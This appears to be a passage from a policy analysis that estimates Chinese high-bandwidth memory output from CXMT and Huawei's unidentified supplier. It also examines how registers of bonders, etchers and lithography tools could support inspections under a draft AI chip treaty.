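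CXMT's revenue figures set a rough ceiling on its HBM sales. In 2025 DDR brought in 32 percent of its revenue and LPDDR 66 percent, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026), which leaves about 2 percent for everything else, including any HBM. Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026) gives the year's revenue as 61.8 billion yuan, so products other than DDR and LPDDR brought in about 1.2 billion yuan, or $180 million.

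At $13.36 a gigabyte, TrendForce's price before the increase expected in 2027, $180 million would buy about 14 million GB, or roughly 850,000 stacks of 16 GB or 570,000 of 24 GB. The $180 million equals half a percent of the $35 billion world market. Because Yicai's percentages are rounded, the true remainder could be from 1 to 3 percent, which would halve the ceiling or raise it by half. Other products probably account for much of the remainder. The ceiling also assumes that CXMT did not record HBM sales as DDR sales.

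The same calculation will work less well for 2026. CXMT's revenue reached 50.8 billion yuan in the first quarter alone, mainly because DRAM prices rose quickly, and the company expected 110 to 120 billion yuan for the first half, according to 王 (2026), in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*. Two percent of the half-year figure is about $340 million, nearly twice the ceiling for all of 2025. Higher phone memory prices could therefore raise the ceiling on unreported HBM sales even if CXMT made no more stacks.

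CXMT could disclose much more without revealing its yields. Its written reply to the Shanghai exchange shows that the exchange asked about its products, customers, revenue and costs before the listing. The exchange could also ask for HBM revenue, which SK Hynix and Micron have sometimes disclosed. Investors could then compare that revenue with the wafer count.

### Why a learning maker is harder to count

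Suppose CXMT devotes 10,000 wafers a month to HBM3E, which is close to what AI Frontiers' February 2026 estimate implies. If the three leading companies had 97 percent of HBM wafers and processed between 350,000 and 500,000 a month, the other 3 percent would be about 11,000 to 15,000. CXMT could easily spare that many, since its three main factories, in Hefei and Beijing, can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, according to EconoTimes.

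The example assumes that each wafer holds 400 dies of 24 gigabits, slightly fewer than SK Hynix's HBM3 density would allow, and that each stack has eight DRAM dies. It also assumes that the reported yield is the share of all dies that end up in working stacks.

| Combined yield | Stacks a month | Gigabytes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100,000 | 2.4 million |
| 30% | 150,000 | 3.6 million |
| 70% | 350,000 | 8.4 million |

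The same wafers produce 1.5 times as many stacks at a 30 percent yield as at 20 percent, and 3.5 times as many at 70 percent. Rising from 20 to 30 percent matters far more than a ten-point gain would at SK Hynix, where going from 65 to 75 percent would raise output by only 15 percent.

Yield estimates for a new maker also go out of date sooner. The share of working dies from Samsung's newest DRAM process rose from under 30 percent in 2024 to over 80 percent by early 2026. If CXMT improved as fast, an estimate based on its October yield could be less than half of actual output within two years, even if the wafer count stayed correct. CXMT's output is also harder to estimate because it makes two versions of HBM3E. The updated version should have a higher yield, but nobody outside the company knows how many of each it makes.

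Published yields for CXMT's simpler products have not been reliable either. TrendForce relayed reports that the company's DDR5 yield was 80 percent, up from 50 percent at the start, with a target of 90 percent by the end of 2025. But in mid-2025, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* relayed a figure just above 50 percent. The first figure implies about 60 percent more working dies from the same wafers than the second. Estimates for HBM3E can go wrong in even more ways because, unlike DDR5, it requires stacking.

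Inspectors inside the factory would need to know how losses are split between the front end and stacking to plan their work, even though the split makes no difference to the output. At 30 percent front-end yield and 70 percent stacking yield, the 10,000 wafers supply 1.2 million good dies. These make 150,000 stacks, of which 105,000 work and 45,000 fail. With the two yields reversed, the factory assembles 350,000 stacks, of which 105,000 work and 245,000 fail. Since a maker can hide good stacks by reporting them as failures, inspectors would then have more than five times as many failed stacks to store and retest.

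The gigabyte figures in the table are also uncertain because, according to Tom's Hardware, CXMT has not published its specifications. Smaller dies would give more stacks per wafer but fewer gigabytes per stack. Bandwidth is even less certain, because memory labeled HBM3E could move about 30 percent less data than expected if it performs like HBM3.

### Huawei's unidentified supplier

Huawei's HBM is harder to count than CXMT's because the maker is unknown. Downing reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source, and counts based on wafers, base dies, bonders or revenue all start from a known maker.

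An outsider can still estimate memory output from the number of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators of all types in 2025. If Huawei made that many Ascend 950PRs in a year, each with the promised 128 GB of memory, they would hold about 102 million GB. Making that much memory from 16-gigabit dies as dense as SK Hynix's HBM3 would take about 9,500 wafers a month at a combined yield of 70 percent, or 33,000 at 20 percent. An older process would need more wafers. A separate plant of that size would be hard to overlook, but the same production would take up only 3 to 11 percent of CXMT's reported capacity.

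Earlier reports said that XMC, a chip foundry in Wuhan, would provide the wafers and SJSemi, a packaging company, would stack the dies. "Wafers" could mean that XMC makes the DRAM itself, or that it adds TSVs to another company's wafers, possibly CXMT's. Downing attributes Chinese memory output to CXMT, the flash-memory maker YMTC, a few smaller factories, and plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, so there are other places to look.

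| Possible source | Reason to suspect it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| XMC and SJSemi | Earlier reports linked them to Huawei's HBM | Neither is a large DRAM maker |
| CXMT | It has by far the most DRAM capacity of any Chinese company | Its HBM3E was still at the sample stage in October, and the customers named are T-Head and Cambricon |
| Samsung or SK Hynix dies | Huawei held a large stockpile from late 2024 | Huawei presents the memory as its own |
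| An undisclosed factory | It would explain why Huawei names no source | No public evidence of one has appeared |

The possibilities can overlap. Huawei could design the stack and its base die, buy DRAM dies from one company and pay another to stack them. It could also change suppliers between batches.

A teardown would be the quickest way to narrow the list. An analyst would cut through one stack to count and measure its dies. They would then remove the top layers of a DRAM die and compare its circuit layout with those of known products. A layout that matched CXMT's DDR5, for example, would point to CXMT even if another company had added the TSVs. The size of the memory cells would show how advanced the manufacturing process was. If the layout matched nothing on file, a new DRAM maker would be much more likely.

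The joints between the dies would help identify the equipment used to stack them. Solder bumps surrounded by film suggest one kind of bonder, bumps surrounded by a moulded liquid suggest SK Hynix's method, and copper joined directly to copper means hybrid bonding. The joints are weaker evidence of who stacked the dies, because several packaging companies could own the same machines. Separately, the base die's layout and process might reveal which foundry made it.

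An analyst would need to tear down at least one 950PR and one 950DT, because Huawei uses a different kind of memory in each, and then more from later batches in case the supplier changed. A teardown could also explain why the Atlas 350 card has 112 GB of memory when Huawei had promised 128 GB. The difference is one-eighth of the promised capacity, which would fit a design that switches off a faulty part of the memory, although Huawei may have changed the specification instead. If the missing 16 GB is physically there, a count based on usable capacity would understate how much memory the supplier had made.

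Even a perfect teardown shows only who made the memory, not how much they made. But knowing the supplier would give inspectors a factory to visit and machines to count.

Huawei appears unable to get enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory for its planned flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT. It told some customers that the chip would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory because Chinese makers could not produce enough, according to a report by The Information that Stan (2026) relayed on 4 November in *HBM smuggling*. The claim comes from unnamed people, and the accounts disagree on timing. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, puts the customer briefings in early December, a month after Stan's article appeared.

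### A design that would change the count

Huawei is also working on a different kind of stack. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) reports that Huawei's paper is listed in the draft programme, dated 23 November, for ISSCC, a major chip-design conference in February 2027. Peddie says the design has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, and five layers joined by bonding whole wafers copper to copper. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that its data pins are twice as dense as those in Samsung's and SK hynix's current products.

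The extra lines would let Huawei match the bandwidth of the newest Korean stacks with memory that is slower per line, if it could manufacture the connections. HBM3 runs each line at about 6.4 gigabits a second. At that speed, 4,096 lines would carry about 3.3 TB a second, as much as Samsung's fastest HBM4.

Even if all five layers of Huawei's stack were 24-gigabit DRAM dies, it would hold only 15 GB, less than half as much as a 12-high HBM3E stack. The two would count equally under a limit on the number of stacks, but Huawei's would count almost three times as much under a limit on bandwidth.

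Yield may decide whether the design reaches production, because bonding whole wafers joins bad dies along with good ones. If 95 percent of dies work, 77 percent of five-layer stacks have no bad die. That share falls to 33 percent if 80 percent of dies work, and to almost zero if 30 percent do. Spare circuits could make some stacks with bad dies usable. Huawei would still need a supplier whose process is much more mature than CXMT's HBM3E process appears to be, and a conference paper does not show that Huawei has one.

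If Huawei did find such a supplier, inspectors would have to look for wafer bonders, probably in a wafer factory rather than at a packaging company such as SJSemi.

### Earlier forecasts of Chinese output

Forecasts of Chinese HBM have mostly been too optimistic.

| Forecast or early report | What happened |
|---|---|
| CXMT mass-producing HBM2 about two years ahead of a 2026 target | No Chinese maker had HBM in volume by November 2026 |
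| CXMT's DDR5 in volume by May or June 2025 | No evidence of volume shipments by July |
| CXMT's HBM3 delayed to the second half of 2026 | Samples labelled HBM3E in 2026, performing more like HBM3 |
| Chinese companies making about 7 million stacks in 2026 | CXMT's limited production due only at the end of the year |

Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* gave a reason to doubt the HBM2 report it relayed. CXMT had only started to acquire the equipment earlier that year, and the article noted that reaching mass production with decent yields usually takes at least one year and more likely two. Either CXMT made far less HBM2 than "mass production" suggests, or it gave up on the product. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports the delay to HBM3. CXMT may have moved its effort to HBM3E, which it began developing as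 early as 2024, according to Reuters.

The figure of 7 million stacks is AI Frontiers' estimate. To make that many in the last two months of 2026 at a yield of 25 percent, CXMT would have needed about 280,000 wafers a month. That is nearly all the capacity EconoTimes reports for CXMT, which earned 98 percent of its 2025 revenue from ordinary memory. Huawei's supplier may have made some of the stacks, but if Downing is right that no Chinese maker has reached volume production, the total was probably far below 7 million.

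CXMT's ordinary DRAM business grew quickly, while its progress in HBM has been much slower. Yicai's industry sources put its share of the world DRAM market at 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The research firm Omdia, cited by 王, put it at 7.67 percent between those dates, and Counterpoint put it at 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are not all from one series, and the last two measure revenue, so they reflect prices as well as output, but they all indicate that its share rose.

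The growth in ordinary DRAM matters for HBM because a maker can convert an existing line by adding TSV machines. If CXMT converted 100,000 of its 300,000 wafers a month and reached a combined yield of 70 percent, it would make 3.5 million 8-high stacks, or 84 million GB, a month. That is around half of what SK Hynix's reported wafers would produce at the yields in the earlier worked example. CXMT is far from this output, but it already has most of what it would need, so past delays are a poor guide to how long the next step will take. Inspectors would do better to watch deliveries of TSV machines and bonders than to rely on forecasts of stack output.

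### Whether a new maker admits inspectors

A fourth maker would not by itself make HBM much harder to count. Existing makers already add sites, and their output can still be counted. SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana, for example, will add one more place for inspectors to visit and one more flow of dies to record. A new company would add the same kind of work if it declared its inventory, gave every stack an ID and let inspectors retest its failed parts.

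CXMT could become such a company. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumes that the United States and China would lead the agreement together, so inspectors would have the same access to CXMT as to Micron. In the 10,000-wafer example, an outsider who knew the wafer count could say only that CXMT made between 1.2 and 1.8 million stacks a year. An estimate of 1.5 million could be off by 300,000 stacks, enough for 37,500 accelerators with eight stacks each. If inspectors could count the stacks to within 1 percent, the error would be about 15,000 stacks, enough for fewer than 2,000 accelerators.

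Even without inspectors, analysts can learn something from CXMT's accounts. They know which company to study, where its factories are and how much it earns. Their estimate may be poor, but it can improve as CXMT publishes more. For now, the error barely affects the world total, because 300,000 stacks are 0.3 percent of an annual output of 100 million. It matters much more to a government that wants to know how many accelerators China can build.

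Even this kind of estimate is impossible for Huawei's supplier. It has made no declarations to check, and outsiders can't compare its wafers with its stacks. If it makes enough memory for 100,000 accelerators, even an exact count of every other maker's output would miss all of it. The number of makers is therefore a poor measure of how well an agreement could count HBM, because the output of five makers that admit inspectors would be easier to count than that of three known makers and one hidden one.

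An agreement could require Huawei to name its memory supplier. The draft treaty already contains a suitable penalty, which is that AI chip production must stop wherever inspectors cannot track it. Inspectors could check Huawei's answer by buying Ascend accelerators and reading the identity in each stack's base die. A stack made after the agreement took effect but with no registered identity would show that Huawei had another source. This would work for accelerators sold on the open market, but not for those Huawei kept in data centres that inspectors could not enter.

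## New makers of bonding machines

Whoever makes Huawei's memory needs bonders to stack it. Four non-Chinese vendors had more than 95 percent of HBM bonder sales in the first three quarters of 2025, so a register of their machines might lead inspectors to an undeclared Chinese factory. But at least five Chinese companies now make or are developing their own bonders, and the foreign vendors' records don't cover those machines.

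### Foreign bonders in China

Hanmi is the most likely foreign supplier. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) cites a Korean press report that Chinese memory makers were ordering more thermocompression bonders as they expanded HBM2 production. These orders were probably for small or future lines, since, according to Downing, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume even in November 2026. The press report doesn't give the number of machines, and it can't be worked out from Hanmi's revenue, because the company's foreign sales, nearly 90 percent of its total in early 2025, combine China with Micron.

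A new HBM line needs few bonders. In the earlier example, CXMT puts 10,000 wafers a month into HBM3E and has 1.2 to 2.8 million good dies to stack each month, depending on where its losses occur. That would take two to four machines at 1,000 dies an hour, or four to eight at 500. If Chinese customers accounted for 5 percent of Hanmi's HBM bonder sales in the first three quarters of 2025, they spent about $12 million. At the two prices used earlier, that would have bought five to ten machines, enough for the whole line. A sale of that size would be hard to notice in Hanmi's total revenue but easy to see in a register that listed each machine.

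Hanmi was still looking for Chinese customers in March 2026. It first showed its "2.5D TC Bonder" at SEMICON China, a trade fair in Shanghai, according to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026). Machines of this type put processors and memory side by side in one package. By October Hanmi was showing five 2.5D packaging systems, Chiang reports. The register would have to list them separately from HBM bonders, and inspectors would have to check whether a buyer could adapt them to stack memory.

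An entry can also mislead if the named buyer is acting for another company. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, the flash-memory maker YMTC and SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, had obtained American equipment through shell companies and partner firms that deceived the exporters. The register should therefore record where the vendor's engineers installed each machine, as well as who paid for it.

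### What the American export rules cover

In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of loose HBM stacks and some of the machines that make them. CSIS reports that the new rules required exporters to get a licence to sell advanced TSV equipment anywhere in China, while still trying to allow sales of TSV equipment for older kinds of chips. The rules did not cover hybrid bonding equipment, according to AI Frontiers. The reported Chinese orders for thermocompression bonders came more than four months after the rules, which suggests that Hanmi could still sell these bonders to at least some Chinese memory makers.

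The rules can apply to vendors outside the United States. They potentially cover any chip-making tool that contains even one chip made with American equipment, and almost every modern tool contains one. Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries are exempt, but South Korea is not. If the United States added HBM bonders to the list, Hanmi would need an American licence to ship one from South Korea to China. American officials would then get much of the information needed for a register from the licence applications. Besi could still ship from the Netherlands unless the Dutch government adopted a similar rule.

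Export restrictions also depend on who the buyer is. Companies on the American Entity List can't buy from American firms without a special licence, and for some of them the restrictions cover many more tools. CXMT is not on the Entity List. AI Frontiers attributes this largely to lobbying by Japan on behalf of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, and reports that American officials considered adding CXMT in 2025 but seem to have shelved the idea. In November 2025 the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for one year. The rule would have extended the restrictions to companies that a listed firm mostly owns.

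CXMT may not need many more foreign tools for now, because it had probably acquired enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers. Machines aren't used up the way a stockpile of memory is, so this presumably means that CXMT has enough for the expansion it has planned until then. After that, according to the analysis, CXMT will probably have trouble increasing its output and moving to newer generations. The estimate covers chip-making equipment in general, and it is unclear how many bonders that includes. Vendors would have to declare past sales as well as new ones, or the register would miss everything CXMT bought before the agreement.

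AI Frontiers recommends that the United States also restrict hybrid bonding systems, along with machines that measure the alignment of dies or cut wafers with plasma. Such a ban could slow CXMT, but it would also make the register less useful. When a foreign bonder is shipped to Hefei under a licence, there is a record of it in South Korea or the Netherlands, and the vendor's engineers keep visiting the machine. If a ban led CXMT to buy a Chinese bonder instead, no foreign company would know about it.

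Export controls are already pushing Chinese companies in this direction. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that China's largest equipment makers are buying their way into hybrid bonding. Analysts cited there explain that the controls limit China's access to tools for making smaller transistors, which leaves denser stacking as one of the few ways to catch up.

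### Chinese bonder makers

A new Chinese bonder may be announced before any memory factory uses it. A customer first tests a sample and decides whether to approve the machine, and the vendor delivers it in volume only after approval.

Piotech, a listed company that mainly makes machines for depositing thin films, is the furthest along of the new makers. In its 2025 annual report, published under its Chinese name 拓荆科技, the company describes two kinds of hybrid bonder. One, the Dione 300, joins whole wafers to an accuracy of around 100 nanometres. Memory and logic chipmakers use it in volume production and have placed repeat orders. A customer was testing a faster and more accurate version.

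Piotech's other machine, the Pleione 300, bonds single dies to a wafer, also to within about 100 nanometres. Piotech intends this one for HBM, and a customer was still testing it at the end of 2025. But Piotech had already received repeat orders for the companion machine that cleans and activates the surfaces before bonding, so at least one customer seems to have moved past a single trial of the process.

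The Chinese bonding machine with the best evidence of volume use joins whole wafers, the method Huawei's planned five-layer memory would need. Piotech reports that EV Group and Tokyo Electron still hold most of the world market for wafer-level bonding equipment, so a register would have to include both companies to cover this method.

Naura, China's largest chip-equipment maker, also has both kinds of hybrid bonder. Its Qomola HPD30 places single dies and had passed a customer's process test by March 2026, according to TrendForce. The customer was starting to use it by the time of Naura's half-year report, according to ETNews' *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (2026). Neither account names the customer or the product, so the machine could be stacking processors rather than memory.

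Precision Intelligent Technology, also known as PrecisioNext, makes thermocompression bonders in Dongguan. The company says it has made prototypes for more than ten customers and launched a new model, the Loong Advance, that suits HBM and needs no flux (Photonics Online, 2025). A prototype shows that the machine can join a customer's parts, but the customer may not have bought a machine. The company has made large deliveries to a maker of optical modules, but these were of a different machine.

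Dongguan Precision Intelligent Technology reports in its press release, *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough*, that its Loong machines are accurate to within 1 micrometre and were tested successfully in CoWoS packaging. The stated accuracy is better than the 2 micrometres ASMPT gives for its Firebird bonder, though the companies may measure accuracy differently. ASMPT has more than 500 thermocompression machines in mass production. Precision Intelligent Technology has published nothing comparable, and a buyer can't tell from accuracy alone how many of the stacks will work.

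The press release also claims 25 percent higher throughput than foreign competitors, which its own figures make doubtful. At the stated rates of 150°C a second for heating and 50°C a second for cooling, going from 60°C to 280°C and back would take about 5.9 seconds. The bond head that Colosimo and colleagues tested in 2014 needed about 3 seconds, not counting the pause at the top. The Loong could make up some of the time by releasing dies while they are still hot, or by moving faster between them.

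The evidence for the other two companies, Maxwell and U-Precision, is thin. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* relays a Korean report that both, along with Naura, are developing tools to assemble HBM. In a forum post, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, tokenanalyst writes, citing the securities regulator's website, that U-Precision (Beijing Huazhuo Precision Technology) filed in February 2026 to begin preparing for a stock-market listing. If the listing goes ahead, the prospectus could show whether the company has sold any bonders. Another forum post, *Bonding and HBM equipment situation*, credits Maxwell with progress and names a further company, Weijian Intelligent, whose 1.5-micrometre machine supports thermocompression. Inspectors could use both posts as leads, but neither is good evidence of a delivery.

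| Maker and machine | Stage reached | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Piotech, wafer-to-wafer hybrid | Volume delivery | about 0.1 micrometres |
| Piotech, die-to-wafer hybrid for HBM | Sample under test, end of 2025 | about 0.1 micrometres |
| Naura, die-to-wafer hybrid | Passed a customer's process test, entering use in 2026 | none |
| Naura, wafer-to-wafer hybrid | Announced | none |
| Precision Intelligent Technology, thermocompression | Prototypes for customers | 1 micrometre |
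| U-Precision and Maxwell, HBM stacking tools | Reportedly in development | none |

No Chinese machine that stacks single dies was publicly known to have reached volume delivery, although Piotech's may have progressed since the end of 2025. The vendors' figures don't include speeds in dies per hour, so an inspectorate would have to time these machines itself.

### What a partial register shows

If a register lists ten imported bonders at Chinese memory factories, and each places 1,000 dies an hour for 720 hours a month, together they can build at most 900,000 eight-high stacks a month. This is the limit on Chinese output only if China has no other bonders. The next table adds Chinese-made machines that work at half the speed.

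| Chinese-made bonders | All bonders in China | Most 8-high stacks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.9 million |
| 10 | 20 | 1.35 million |
| 40 | 50 | 2.7 million |
| 100 | 110 | 5.4 million |

The register lists ten machines in every row. It still gives a minimum number of bonders in China, provided that vendors report when an owner scraps a machine or sends it abroad. It no longer gives a maximum for the number of stacks China could make. It doesn't give a minimum for output either, because the ten imported machines might be idle or used to attach processors.

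A fairly small number of unlisted machines could make a large difference. If CXMT converted 100,000 wafers a month to HBM and reached a combined yield of 70 percent, its 3.5 million stacks would contain 28 million DRAM dies. The ten imported bonders could place 7.2 million of those dies, and 58 Chinese-made bonders could place the rest, not counting the dies in failed stacks. One vendor could deliver the 58 machines within a year by building five a month, far fewer than Hanmi's newest plant can build.

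Piotech and Naura both publish regular reports, but these are a poor substitute for a register of Chinese-made bonders. Piotech's review of 2025 says the company has shipped more than 3,400 deposition chambers in total, but gives no such figure for bonders. Piotech also applied to withhold some information as sensitive. It records revenue only after a customer has installed, tested and accepted a machine, so a bonder on trial may be stacking memory in the customer's factory before it appears in any sales figure. A treaty register would therefore have to count machines when they leave the vendor, including samples and loans.

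If China joined the agreement, as Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, its vendors could make the same declarations as Hanmi. Piotech would list each bonder it had shipped, and inspectors would look for those machines at CXMT. The ceiling would then work again for China, though inspectors would also have to find any vendors that had not declared their machines, which could be difficult while the industry is growing. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) describes leading toolmakers raising money and buying other companies in one of their strongest periods of growth in years, so a small bonder maker could change owner and name between two declarations.

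If China stayed out, the foreign register would still provide some warning. A new Chinese site that ordered its first three bonders from Hanmi would be worth watching. If CXMT expanded HBM production after its orders from Hanmi stopped, it would be using either stockpiled machines or new ones from Chinese vendors. Inspectors could check the first explanation against foreign vendors' past sales.

### Registering other tools instead

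An agreement could register a different type of machine instead of bonders, but China is replacing most of the other tools for HBM with its own at least as quickly. ETNews describes progress at Naura, at AMEC, which specializes in etching, and at Hwatsing, which specializes in polishing. TrendForce relays a Chinese online report about Changchuan's tester.

| Step | What Chinese makers can supply |
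|---|---|
| Etching holes for TSVs | AMEC has an established product |
| Filling the holes with copper | Naura launched a plating machine in 2026 |
| Polishing wafers | Hwatsing has supplied HBM lines at a leading Chinese memory maker |
| Thinning wafers | Hwatsing shipped its first new machine for advanced memory in early 2026 |
| Cutting wafers with plasma | A major Chinese customer is testing AMEC's machine |
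| Measuring alignment after hybrid bonding | Piotech's machine has passed a customer's tests |
| Testing memory | Changchuan can mass-produce testers for memory above 256 gigabits |
| Printing DRAM circuits | CXMT relies heavily on lithography machines from ASML |

A register of foreign TSV etchers would probably have a bigger gap than a register of foreign bonders, because AMEC was selling TSV etchers before it began to develop its other packaging equipment. Etchers would otherwise be the best alternative to bonders, since a maker must add them to turn an ordinary DRAM line into an HBM line. ETNews reports that AMEC aims to cover at least 70 percent of the types of equipment used in advanced packaging within five years, through its own research and acquisitions. Hwatsing's polishers are stronger evidence of replacement than AMEC's target, because they are already on HBM lines.

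Lithography is the exception. CXMT has stockpiled ASML's immersion machines, which print DRAM circuits through a thin layer of water. CSIS reports that American rules restrict ASML's Twinscan NXT:2000i and anything at least as capable, but AI Frontiers notes that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell older immersion machines to China. CXMT can make finer circuits with these older machines by printing a layer in several passes, though this is slower and causes more defects.

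A register of lithography machines could be nearly complete for the most advanced models, but it would give a very loose limit on HBM output because the same machines print ordinary DRAM, CXMT's main business. If CXMT turned all 300,000 of its monthly wafers into HBM at a combined yield of 70 percent, it would make 10.5 million 8-high stacks a month. In the 10,000-wafer example, at the yields Reuters reported, it makes 100,000 to 150,000 a month. A limit based on lithography would therefore be at least 70 times too high.

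Lithography records would be more useful for finding hidden factories. A company could bond memory on unlisted Chinese machines in an ordinary building, but it would still need DRAM dies that someone had printed on lithography machines. If ASML's records accounted for every immersion machine in China, inspectors would have a list of places where the dies could have been made. AI Frontiers recommends that the United States press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China, so that they wear out sooner. An inspectorate might prefer that the servicing continue, because ASML's engineers see where the machines are when they visit.

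### New vendors outside China

South Korea is also gaining bonder makers. Hanwha Semitech, which already sells thermocompression bonders, developed its first hybrid bonder with SK Hynix in 2021. It planned to launch a second, the SHB2 Nano, in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *Hybrid Bonder Market Could Hit $2B by 2028* (2025). LG Electronics announced in July 2025 that it had begun work on a hybrid bonder, which the industry expects it to finish by 2028, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"20 Trillion Won Bonder Market" LG and Hanwha Join* (2025). TrendForce's *Hanmi Reportedly Eyes Hybrid Bonders by 2027* (2025) reports that Samsung's subsidiary SEMES is developing one too.

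Each of these companies would add another declaration to the register without creating a new kind of problem. South Korea could hold LG to the same reporting rules as Hanmi. If Samsung bought LG's machines, inspectors could also check some of Samsung's bonders against an outside company's records, which they can't do with SEMES's.

There would be time to add the new vendors to the register before their hybrid bonders mattered much for HBM. In 2025, Korean analysts expected hybrid bonding to account for about half of HBM production by 2028. By July 2026, Korean suppliers were developing hybrid bonding for the generations after HBM5 (Daniel, 2026, *South Korean suppliers ramp up hybrid bonding R&D beyond HBM5*). Hanmi's hybrid bonder factory has also been delayed, from the second half of 2026 to the first half of 2027.

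As with thermocompression bonders, revenue is a poor guide to the number of machines. TrendForce relays an estimate that the hybrid bonder market could reach 2.8 trillion won in 2028, at about 4 billion won a machine, or about 700 machines. Hanmi's chairman, Kwak Dong-shin, puts the price at more than 10 billion won, at which the same revenue would mean fewer than 280 machines. Kwak had a reason to make hybrid bonders sound expensive, because Hanmi was selling thermocompression bonders, the alternative. But 4 billion won looks too low, since SK Hynix reportedly paid ASMPT that much for each ordinary thermocompression bonder.
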